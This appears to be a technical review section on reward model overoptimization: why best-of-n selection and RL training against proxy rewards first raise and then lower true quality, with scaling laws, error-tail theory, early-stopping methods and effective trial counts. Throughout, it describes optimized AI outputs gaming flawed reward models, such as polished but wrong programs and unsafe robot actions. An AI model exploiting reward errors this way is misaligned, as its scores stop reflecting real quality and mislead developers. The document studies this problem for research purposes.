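In the Gaussian model, the winner of best-of-n has an average proxy reward of s·m(n) and an average gold reward of λ·s·m(n), where s is the proxy's standard deviation and λ is the share of its variance due to real quality. Researchers usually plot both rewards against √K, where K is the KL divergence from the reference policy. Plotting them against m(n) instead would barely change the shape of the curves, because m(n) is almost proportional to √K. The ratio m(n)/√K is 1.28 at n = 2, 1.32 at n = 100 and 1.35 at n = 60,000.

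A pure trial count therefore predicts that the proxy and gold rewards, plotted against √K, follow nearly straight lines from the origin, with slopes of about 1.3s and 1.3λs. The gold reward never falls, and the inflation, which is the gap between the lines, also grows in proportion to √K. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the lines are exactly straight, with slopes of √2·s and √2·λs.

For best-of-n, only the gold curve can test the prediction. The proxy curve depends only on n and the distribution of proxy scores under the reference policy, so it would look the same whether the scores were perfect or pure noise.

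### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues made the founding measurements in 2022, using the gold model and the smaller proxy models introduced earlier. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers shifted every model's scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. With d = √K, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

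- best-of-n: d(α − βd),
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and change with the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to data already collected.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). The caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted maximum scores gives α/(2β), which is the peak's position rather than its height. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at the origin, so Gao and colleagues think the formula probably fails there, but the alternatives they tried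 extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the winner among ten samples was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the winner was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Among 30,000, the winner was an answer about a pothole. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model also makes mistakes.

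The proxy reward from best-of-n was nearly linear in √K but slightly concave, whereas Gaussian scores would give a slightly convex curve. The highest proxy scores may therefore have been less extreme than they would be under a Gaussian distribution. Repeated responses could also have made the curve concave, because some of the extra samples would then duplicate earlier ones.

The rise and fall also appears in recent training runs with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on scores from rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. In a medical run, the gold score on a harder benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

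### Why noise cannot explain the downturn

As noted earlier, independent Gaussian noise alone cannot explain the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues show that the same is approximately true of independent errors confined to a narrow range. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to noise, and most of β to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

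This interpretation suits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning, because α is the initial slope of the gold reward in the best-of-n formula. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gold reward at one nat, which already includes some of the curve's bend.

An inaccurate reward model need not cause a downturn. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward, which leaves the ranking perfect. With best-of-n, gold reward can fall only if higher-scoring responses are worse on average than lower-scoring ones somewhere in the ranking. Heavy-tailed errors or errors that depend on quality can produce such a reversal.

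To illustrate how the bend affects a forecast, suppose that s = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The gold reward peaks at 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 150. A developer who measured both rewards at n = 10 and relied on the trial count would forecast the gold reward and the inflation by multiplying their measured values by m(n)/m(10).

| n | Actual gold reward | Forecast gold reward | Actual inflation | Forecast inflation |
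|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 1.71 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 1.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 1.67 | 3.20 | 2.18 |

At n = 10,000, the forecasts of inflation and gold reward are both wrong by about 1.0. For the inflation, that is an error of a third, which might be tolerable. But the forecast gold reward is more than two and a half times the actual one, and the developer would expect it to rise steadily with more search when it has actually been falling since n = 150.

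Other results from the same experiments fit the trial count better. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, optimization improved the gold reward by less, because the larger policy was better to begin with. But the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. We would expect this from the trial count if the reward model's errors were about equally spread out over both policies' responses.

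Retraining the reward model partway through a search is another way to separate noise from the bend. Gao and colleagues consider a policy that covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If the stage distances sum to d and α and β stay the same, each stage gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). The total gain exceeds that from a single reward model by βd ln k. The α term is unchanged, so under these assumptions retraining reduces only the loss from the bend.

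*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization diminished over successive rounds, with improvements levelling off after about three. The formula also predicts diminishing returns, but going from three stages to nine should help as much as going from one to three. The comparison is rough because the paper attributes the improvement to reward models that approximated the gold model better with each round, which would also change α and β.

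### One nat buys fewer trials in reinforcement learning

In best-of-n, the KL divergence grows roughly as ln n. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, it grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. Both the rise and the fall in gold reward required far more KL divergence in these runs than in best-of-n.

The training objective doesn't require this extra divergence. With Gaussian scores, best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 3.62 nats and a proxy reward of 2.51 s, while the ideal policy at the same divergence has a proxy reward of 2.69 s. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n and the ideal policy become equivalent in the limit. In its numerical experiments with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between the two policies never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. Much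 of the KL divergence in real training must therefore come from changes that barely raise the proxy reward. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can change in many ways that don't affect either reward.

This makes e^K a poor way to compare the two methods. Suppose a training run needs 20 nats to reach the proxy reward of best-of-100. Its e^K is about 485 million, although by proxy reward its search is equivalent to drawing only 100 samples.

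The curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, but they still don't coincide. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, but it later reached a higher peak in gold reward. A developer who converted a training run into an equivalent n by matching proxy rewards would therefore underestimate the gap early in the run.

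Even within reinforcement learning, KL divergence doesn't determine the inflation. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was essentially all inflation. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. The result is compatible with the information bound, σ√(2K), which only caps the inflation at a given K.

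### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), defines an implicit reward for each response, proportional to ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and adjusts the policy until these rewards agree with the annotators' choices.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths, using 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

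As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Many runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in √K, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so we can't distinguish the two formulas with these data. Win rates can't exceed 100%, so they would flatten even if quality rose steadily with √K. Only the fall in win rate is evidence against a pure trial count.

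It isn't clear what a trial would be in these methods, because the policy does not search for high values of a fixed score. Rafailov and colleagues show that it can drift towards unseen responses for a different reason. Suppose the data contain two responses, y₁ and y₂, and one annotator prefers y₁ while another prefers y₂. If the reference policy makes them equally likely, DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy splits all its probability evenly between them or moves nearly all of it to a third response that nobody has judged. Moving to the third response increases the KL divergence and may lower quality, even though no reward model gave that response a high score.

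DPO also uses KL divergence inefficiently. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs chosen by one reward model and scored its outputs with another. At an average KL divergence of 0.04 nats, the second model's score rose by 0.021, compared with 0.042 for an ideal policy at the same divergence. Since gains at such small divergences grow roughly with the square root of the divergence, the ideal policy could match DPO's gain at about a quarter of the divergence.

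### More comparisons raise the ceiling on true gain

The curves also depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that more data generally gave higher gold rewards, but found no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one.

Their theory assumes a large set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, may use them in any way, and chooses a policy whose average KL divergence is at most K from a reference policy that has no information about the rewards. The expected gain in gold reward is then at most

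σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit involving K follows from the same inequality as the information bound on inflation, applied to the gold reward. The limit involving M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected gold reward is the average. The developer therefore can't do better than choosing the best of those 2pM responses, or some other response if they are all below average. This fallback accounts for the 1 inside the logarithm, and the rest is the usual bound on the largest of N Gaussian variables.

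With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, for example, about 600 of the compared responses are relevant to a typical prompt. The gain is then at most 3.6σ, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 6.4 nats doesn't raise that limit. Best-of-n reaches 6.4 nats at about n = 1,600. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by 0.7 nats.

The upper limit cannot be lowered by much. To show this, Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which reveals their complete ranking. When K and p√M are both large, the achievable gain is close to σ√(2·min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, so the upper limit exceeds this gain by at most a factor of about √2. If annotators make random errors of the kind usually assumed for reward models, the gain still grows at the same rate.

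This formula limits the true gain, although it resembles the bound on inflation. The 2pM responses are those the developer has learned something about, whereas the trials in a trials factor are chances for a large error. Extra comparisons raise the limit on true gain and would normally shrink the reward model's errors, but someone who used 2pM as the effective number of trials would conclude that more data makes inflation worse.

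The theory doesn't produce a downturn either. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so the winner's expected gold reward equals its proxy reward, with no inflation. Allowing a larger KL divergence can never lower the expected gold reward of the policy that maximizes this proxy. The gain would only level off if K grew faster than ln(pM), although Aouad and colleagues warn that this risks overoptimization. Expected gold reward can fall only if the reward model uses its data less well than this ideal one.

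To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each training prompt. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy, they fitted the peak rewards of ten models with a constant plus a multiple of some function of M, the amount of data. The share of variance explained (R²) was 0.992 for √ln M, 0.990 for ln M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The peak clearly grows much more slowly than any ordinary power of M. The difference between the two best fits is negligible, and a difference would be hard to detect because √ln M is almost linear in ln M over this range (ln M from 6.4 to 12.6). After rescaling to match at both ends, the two functions differ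 by only about 4% of their range.

With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better than √ln M for the smallest proxy (R² of 0.954 against 0.951). For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √ln M fitted significantly better. It also fitted better when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which they approximated by reweighting the sampled responses. They did not train any policy with reinforcement learning, so their results don't reflect the extra KL divergence that real training uses.

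The match with the theory is looser than these R² values suggest. The test used only new prompts, so none of the comparisons covered its responses. If gold rewards were independent from one response to the next, as the theory assumes, the proxies could not have improved on the reference policy. They improved because neural networks generalize, which the theory represents only through p. The fits also concern the height of the peak, but the theory's practical advice is to let K grow with ln(pM). A direct test of that advice would check whether the KL divergence at the peak increases by about 0.7 nats with each doubling of the data.

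### Measuring the bend directly

A trial count can explain the early part of these curves, where proxy reward, gold reward, and the gap between them all grow roughly as √K. It can't explain why gold reward later falls, why the fall comes later with larger reward models, or why a nat of K has less effect in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. A developer who wants to use a trial count therefore needs to know the K at which the curves start to depart from √K growth.

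Choi and colleagues propose measuring the bend before any optimization. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, they prove that the gold reward at small K rises by approximately A√K + BK. Let Z be the proxy reward, shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and J the gold reward minus its average. Then

- A = √2·E[JZ],
- B = E[JZ²] − (2/3)·E[JZ]·E[Z³].

If the two rewards are jointly Gaussian, B is zero and A is √2·λs, so the formula reduces to the straight line in √K that a trial count predicts. If B is negative, the gain starts to flatten. The formula has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. Almost any well-behaved pair of rewards would give a quadratic in √K near the origin, so the surprising part of their result is that the quadratic still held at 10 nats.

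Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in several collections of repeatedly rated texts and predicted the gain on the rest. Including B reduced the average error by 6 to 34% across collections. But they checked the formula only up to 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 usually exceeds that, at about 0.19 nats. The uncertainty interval for B also included zero in a quarter to a half of the splits. They warn that a negative B indicates that the gain flattens early, not that it will later fall.

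For searches of practical size, the developer needs gold labels for actual winners and can then track the share of the winner's proxy reward that is error. In the Gaussian model, this share is 1 − λ for every n. In the illustrative curve with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, it rises from 57% at n = 10 to 76% at n = 1,000. If human ratings are about as noisy as those considered earlier, labelling 130 winners at each of these values of n would detect the difference at nearly three standard errors.

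The same test works for reinforcement learning because it doesn't require n or K. The developer would label responses from several checkpoints of a training run and compare their gold and proxy rewards. If the share stayed constant, a correction measured in a modest search would still hold in a larger one, at least over the range tested. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the share must have risen, because gold reward fell while proxy reward kept growing.

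## When do more samples make the chosen answer worse?

A rising share of error in the winner's score would explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, but it would not explain why the share rises. A larger search might simply encounter more large errors by chance. Or the errors might be distributed in a way that makes the very highest scores unreliable, so that a larger search only reveals the problem. Two papers from October 2026, by Gui and colleagues and by Yano and colleagues, support the second explanation.

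### What one more sample adds

Gui and colleagues start from the formula behind HedgeTune. With Q(u) as the average gold reward at rank u (the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower), the winner's expected gold reward is

V(n) = ∫Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Drawing one more response changes the result only if the newcomer beats the current best. The gold reward then changes by the difference in Q between their two ranks. The current best lies below rank u and the newcomer above it with probability uⁿ(1 − u), so

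V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is never negative, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so whether the hundredth sample helps depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around the top 1% of the ranking, and for very large n only the extreme top matters.

A small defect among the highest-scoring responses is enough to make more samples harmful. Let Q(u) = u, except that the 1% of responses the reward model scores highest have a gold reward of zero. This lowers the average gold reward from 0.50 to 0.49, a change few benchmarks would detect. But best-of-10 then averages 0.81, best-of-100 averages 0.36, and best-of-1,000 averages almost zero.

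Gui and colleagues also prove that V never has more turning points than Q, so when Q has a single peak, a developer can safely stop at the first n where another sample no longer helps. In the earlier counterexample to HedgeTune, both curves turn twice.

### Errors that bend the curve

Kwa and colleagues' argument about responses above a score threshold also applies to the response chosen by best-of-n. Gui and colleagues derive the limits for a gold reward with a fixed range and an error independent of that reward.

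The table applies their results to answers that are either right (gold reward 1) or wrong (0), with half of them right. The first three errors have standard deviation 1.

| Error | As n grows | Share of right answers in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | keeps rising | 100% |
| Laplace | rises, then levels off | 80% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | rises, then falls back | 50% |
| Gaussian, wider for wrong answers | eventually falls | 0% |

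With Gaussian error, the share is about 97% at n = 1,000, but the remaining mistakes disappear more slowly than any power of n. With Student t errors, the best n was 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three, and 22 to 24 for five. It hardly changed when Gui and colleagues tripled the scale of the noise, so the best n depends more on how heavy the tail is than on the amount of noise.

For independent errors, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of quality, if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors. If the logarithm is not concave, Q falls somewhere for some mixture of good and bad responses.

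The last row of the table shows that more samples can make the chosen answer worse even when the error has a light tail, if the error is wider for some responses than for others. At a large score s, the log-density of a Gaussian error is roughly −s²/(2σ²). A difference in σ changes this in proportion to s², while a difference in quality changes it only in proportion to s. As the number of samples grows, the chosen response's gold reward therefore tends to the quality level with the widest error. If that is the lowest level, a large enough search does worse than a random draw. Yu and colleagues suggest that widths could become unequal because larger searches pick more atypical responses, unlike those the reward model learned from. If such responses are also worse on average, the widest errors would fall on bad answers.

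Gui and colleagues checked the theory in 162 simulated settings, which combined three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between score and quality, with n up to 512. When quality was uniformly distributed, the gold reward did not fall under Gaussian or Laplace error. It did fall under Student t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom, at every correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising at n = 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall. A higher correlation delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best n from 12 to 32.

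Another 12 settings had Gaussian errors of unequal width. The gold reward eventually fell as n grew in four of the six settings with the widest errors on bad responses, but in none of the six with the widest errors on good responses. In the worst of these four, the gold reward peaked at n = 4, and by n = 512 the chosen response was worse than a random one. In another, the gold reward fell after n = 32 even though the scores had a rank accuracy of 0.83 (roughly, the share of pairs ranked correctly).

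In this theory, whether the gold reward falls depends on the shape of the error, and n only determines whether the search is large enough for the fall to appear. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large. Their result is compatible with this theory because they consider the worst case among all errors of a given average size, which include errors whose shape makes the gold reward fall.

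### Downturns in real pools of answers

Gui and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such bends. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and each of 1,319 GSM8K questions, then scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received the question and the answer as usual, none of the eight curves had a statistically clear downturn.

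A clear downturn appeared when a reward model called Tulu-3 8B received only the answer, without the question. Its best n on MATH-500 dropped from 64 to 4, and by n = 256 the share of correct answers was 6 percentage points below its peak. The controls don't support the missing question as the cause. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, the best n was 96, and the later drop was under one point, too small to distinguish from zero. Pairing answers with the wrong questions did not cause a clear downturn either. The answer-only format had also moved the answer into the user's message, which may have caused the downturn.

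They then used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt, scored by 13 reward models on five tasks. The four top-ranked answers were correct less often than the average answer in only six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at n = 2 and lost 5.9 points by n = 32. Three others did best with a single random answer and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

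The wrong programs that scored highest looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to contain a docstring (a description of what the function does), but less likely to contain examples or tests. Whether a high score indicated a correct program also depended on the policy, the model that wrote the programs. The programs Eurus ranked highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. So an n that is safe for one policy may be unsafe for another, even with the same reward model and problems.

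Downturns were rare in these pools, but the reward models date from 2024 or earlier. The pools also had only 32 answers per prompt, which is too few to tell whether downturns are rare in searches of a thousand.

### A contest between right and wrong answers

Yano and colleagues also find that unequal widths matter, but by a different argument. On problems with checkable answers, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers be Gaussian with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers Gaussian with mean μw and standard deviation σw. Best-of-2 beats a single draw exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, that is, when μc exceeds μw. In a large search, the result depends on which standard deviation is larger, because each group's maximum grows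 in proportion to its standard deviation. There are therefore four phases, depending on which group has the larger mean and which has the larger standard deviation.

| | Correct scores more widely spread | Wrong scores more widely spread |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | accuracy rises towards 100% | accuracy rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers score higher on average | accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | accuracy falls towards 0% |

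To estimate where a rise turns into a fall, Yano and colleagues set the two maxima equal, taking each to be √(2 ln n) standard deviations above its mean. Solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp((μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²)).

With a gap of 1 between the means and 0.3 between the widths, n* is e^5.56, or about 260.

Yano and colleagues call n* a leading-order scale. It is not the best n, though it lay close to the optimum in their simulations. With σc = 1, σw = 1.3 and half of the answers correct, the formula gives an n* of about 260, but numerical integration puts the best n near 15. The share of winners that are correct is 71% at n = 15 and 64% at n = 260, and it falls below 50% only after about n = 3,000. The formula is also very sensitive to its inputs. A width gap of 0.25 instead of 0.3 gives an n* of about 3,000, and a gap of 0.35 gives 59.

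The extreme-value approximation can also give the wrong rate of improvement. Suppose the scores of correct answers are twice as widely spread as those of wrong answers. Ignoring logarithmic corrections, the approximation predicts that the failure rate falls as 1/n², while the exact calculation in the paper's appendix gives 1/n³.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory by using recent reward models to score a public dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the wider spread. If the scores were exactly Gaussian, best-of-n would fail in all of these cases once n was large enough.

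The decline can start at a very large n, though. For MATH answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, the published means and variances give an n* of about 4 for a reward model called RAMO, about 70 for a Skywork model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 25,000 for one with 8 billion. The scores are also often not Gaussian. On MATH answers by another language model, Pythia 12B, only 9% of the larger Skywork model's wrong-answer distributions passed a normality test. Yano and colleagues found that accuracy averaged over all problems kept rising up to n = 8,192 for each of the four reward models in their main table, because the gains on some problems outweighed the declines on others.

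### Stopping without labels

A developer generating answers to a new problem doesn't know which are correct. Yano and colleagues therefore fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores collected so far and assume that the component with the higher mean contains the correct answers. If the other component is wider, they compute n* and stop sampling once they have at least n* answers, with a minimum of 32.

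Early stopping recovered part of the loss on the problems where accuracy declined. With the smaller Skywork model, accuracy on these problems fell from 15.8% at n = 32 to 3.7% at n = 8,192, and early stopping raised the latter to 7.9%. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the corresponding figures were 19.0%, 5.7% and 11.6%. A fixed limit of 32 samples would have done better on these problems but would have lowered accuracy on others. Over all problems, early stopping barely changed accuracy, but it used 28% fewer samples with the first reward model and 32% fewer with the second. It can do harm when wrong answers have the higher mean score and correct answers have the wider spread, because it then stops before accuracy recovers. This was the case for only 1.4% of problems.

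Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, also use only the scores. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, assume that the fraction of responses within a distance u of the top is about u^(1/κ), and estimate κ for each prompt from the highest √n scores. A tenth of responses lie within 0.1 of the top if κ = 1, but only one in ten billion if κ = 0.1. Their method's preference for high scores is exponential when κ is small, as in soft best-of-n, and nearly linear when κ is large, as in Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method.

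Hsu and colleagues tested the three methods on math, multiple-choice and chat tasks, with n up to 1,024. Best-of-n typically improved and then declined, and the pessimistic method levelled off early. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and reached higher gold rewards than the pessimistic method. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

They call a large κ a heavy tail, but they mean that scores crowd together near a ceiling, whereas the third position concerns errors that can be enormous. More importantly, the distribution of scores doesn't show which of the high scores are mistakes. Two reward models can produce the same set of scores, and so the same κ, even if one gives the highest scores to the best responses and the other gives them to the worst. Replacing every score r with 1 − (1 − r)² doubles κ but doesn't change the order of the responses,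 so best-of-n still picks the same winner.

Gui and colleagues used their public pools to try to predict where a limit on n would improve accuracy on held-out prompts. They measured success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the spread of the highest scores reached only 0.36, worse than guessing, while those based on the correctness of the four top-ranked answers reached 0.98. Ordinary rank accuracy reached 0.97, so a developer may not need a special measure of the tail, but both of the successful predictors require labels. They could not test Best-of-Tails itself because the pools lacked the normalized scores it needs.

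### The same search with different errors

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, used a simulated robot arm to vary n and the shape of the error separately, holding one fixed while changing the other. At each decision the robot's policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator scored them for progress and safety. The researchers disturbed only the scoring simulator, either by adding Gaussian noise of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

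Across 60 task settings, raising the number of proposals, n, from 1 to 75 increased the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% with exact scores, but only to 47.0% with disturbed ones. A larger n still helped on average, but it did harm in some tasks. With noisy positions, safe completion of a soda-handover task fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. With an arm that responded too weakly, safety violations in a banana task rose from 40% of runs at n = 5 to 80% at n = 50. Each single-task percentage comes from only ten runs, and the researchers selected tasks with strong effects, so the effect sizes are uncertain. The soda result also shows that Gaussian noise in a reward model's inputs can cause harmful errors in its output. If a score depends on whether the gripper reaches an object, small shifts in position can change it abruptly.

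Khattar and colleagues then kept the error fixed and varied n. For decisions with 75 saved proposals, they applied the selection rule to the first n, excluding any that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of decisions that still led to an unsafe action rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. Part of the increase may come from decisions where none of the first five proposals looked safe, because the researchers left those out of the count. Still, the result suggests that the rule encounters more errors of this kind with more trials, though fifteen times as many proposals produced only 1.7 times as many unsafe choices.

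### Data that would settle the question

A developer can establish that a search of a given size is safe, but can't use a finite pool of responses to rule out a downturn at larger sizes. For example, a reward model might have Gaussian errors, except that one response in 100,000 gets a heavy-tailed error. By a bound from Gui and colleagues, these rare errors change the winner's expected gold reward by at most 1% of its range for any n up to 1,000. But for large enough n, the winner is on average no better than a random response.

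Within that limit, the most useful data would resemble the dataset Yano and colleagues used, with thousands of answers to each problem, a correctness label for each answer and scores from current reward models. With 10,000 answers to each of 500 problems, the top 0.1% of the ranking contains 5,000 answers. If those answers were independent, they would be enough to estimate the share that are correct to within about one percentage point, though the estimate would be somewhat less precise in practice. If the share of correct answers rises all the way to the top of the ranking, best-of-n should keep improving until n is around 1,000.

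If the chosen answer gets worse with more samples, the labels can also be used to find out why. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the fraction of wrong answers that score above each level. The curve keeps getting steeper with Gaussian errors, becomes a straight line with Laplace errors, and flattens out with heavy-tailed errors. Comparing it with the same plot for correct answers would show whether wrong answers merely have a wider spread.

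A stricter test would predict the best n without using the top of the ranking. Researchers could take several reward models with similar rank accuracy but different spreads, fit the spreads of correct and wrong scores using only the lower 99% of the ranking, and compare the predicted best n with the measured one. If the predictions were right, a developer could choose n from a few hundred labelled answers per problem. If they were wrong, the errors at the very top would differ in kind from those below, and only labels from the top would help. For open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answers, people would have to judge the chosen answers at several values of n.

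## How many trials do correlated samples and adaptive training amount to?

The trial count for best-of-n is n, because it draws n responses independently from one policy. Most other searches have no such obvious count, because their trials aren't independent. A developer who keeps rewording one response gets many similar candidates, and a training run uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Researchers in several fields replace the raw number of tests with an effective number, but an effective number that works for one purpose can be badly wrong for another.

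### A count made for averages

People in the same household tend to answer survey questions alike. If n answers have pairwise correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many people respond. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the formula to language models that attempt the same problem many times.

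Suppose 1,000 candidates have Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ and pairwise correlation 0.1. The formula gives 9.9 effective candidates, and the largest of ten independent errors averages 1.54σ. But the largest of the 1,000 correlated errors averages √0.9 × 3.24σ = 3.07σ, the same as for about 570 independent errors.

As in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the part of the error that all candidates share adds nothing to the expected maximum. But averaging doesn't reduce it, however many candidates there are. A correlation of 0.1 therefore makes an average much less precise but barely lowers the expected maximum.

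Bay and Yearick therefore claim that the formula is exact only for the fraction of attempts that are correct, and they analyse the selection of a single answer separately. They find that nearly all of the correlation comes from differences between problems. Two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem have a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 because some problems are easier than others. This makes 10,000 attempts at each problem only about as informative as two independent attempts for estimating a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark. Bay and Yearick also compared five sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 math problems and estimated that attempts at a fixed problem have a correlation of about 0.0007.

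That near-zero figure is expected under independent sampling, and it supports counting n trials for best-of-n. Once the prompt and the reward model are fixed, the draws are independent even if the responses look alike. Similar responses may have a narrower spread of errors, but they still count as n trials. In the example, the shared part belongs to the prompt's average error, so it is simplest to count 1,000 trials with an error width of 0.95σ. This also gives the right tail probabilities around the average, whereas 570 trials of width σ would not.

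### Eigenvalue counts in genetics

Geneticists test hundreds of thousands of DNA variants for association with a disease. Neighbouring variants are often inherited together, so the tests are correlated. For k tests, the eigenvalues of the k × k correlation matrix summarize this dependence and always add up to k. If the tests are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1, and if they are identical, one is k and the rest are 0.

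Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, describe several ways to turn eigenvalues into an effective number of tests. One, associated with James Cheverud and Dale Nyholt, is

1 + (k − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/k),

where Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues. Li and Ji's method instead gives each eigenvalue one point if it is at least 1, adds its fractional part, and sums the results.

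Both methods are right when the tests are all uncorrelated or all identical, but they can disagree widely in between. In the earlier example, 100 tests are really ten tests, each repeated ten times, so ten eigenvalues equal 10 and the other ninety equal 0. Li and Ji's method gives the correct answer, 10. Nyholt's gives 91, because it depends only on the average squared correlation, and most pairs of tests are uncorrelated.

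The table applies the formulas to 1,000 Gaussian errors in which every pair has the same correlation.

| Effective number | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey formula | 10 | 2 |
| Nyholt | 990 | 750 |
| Li and Ji | 901 | 501 |
| Matches the expected maximum | 570 | 56 |
| Trials factor at 4σ | 930 | 380 |
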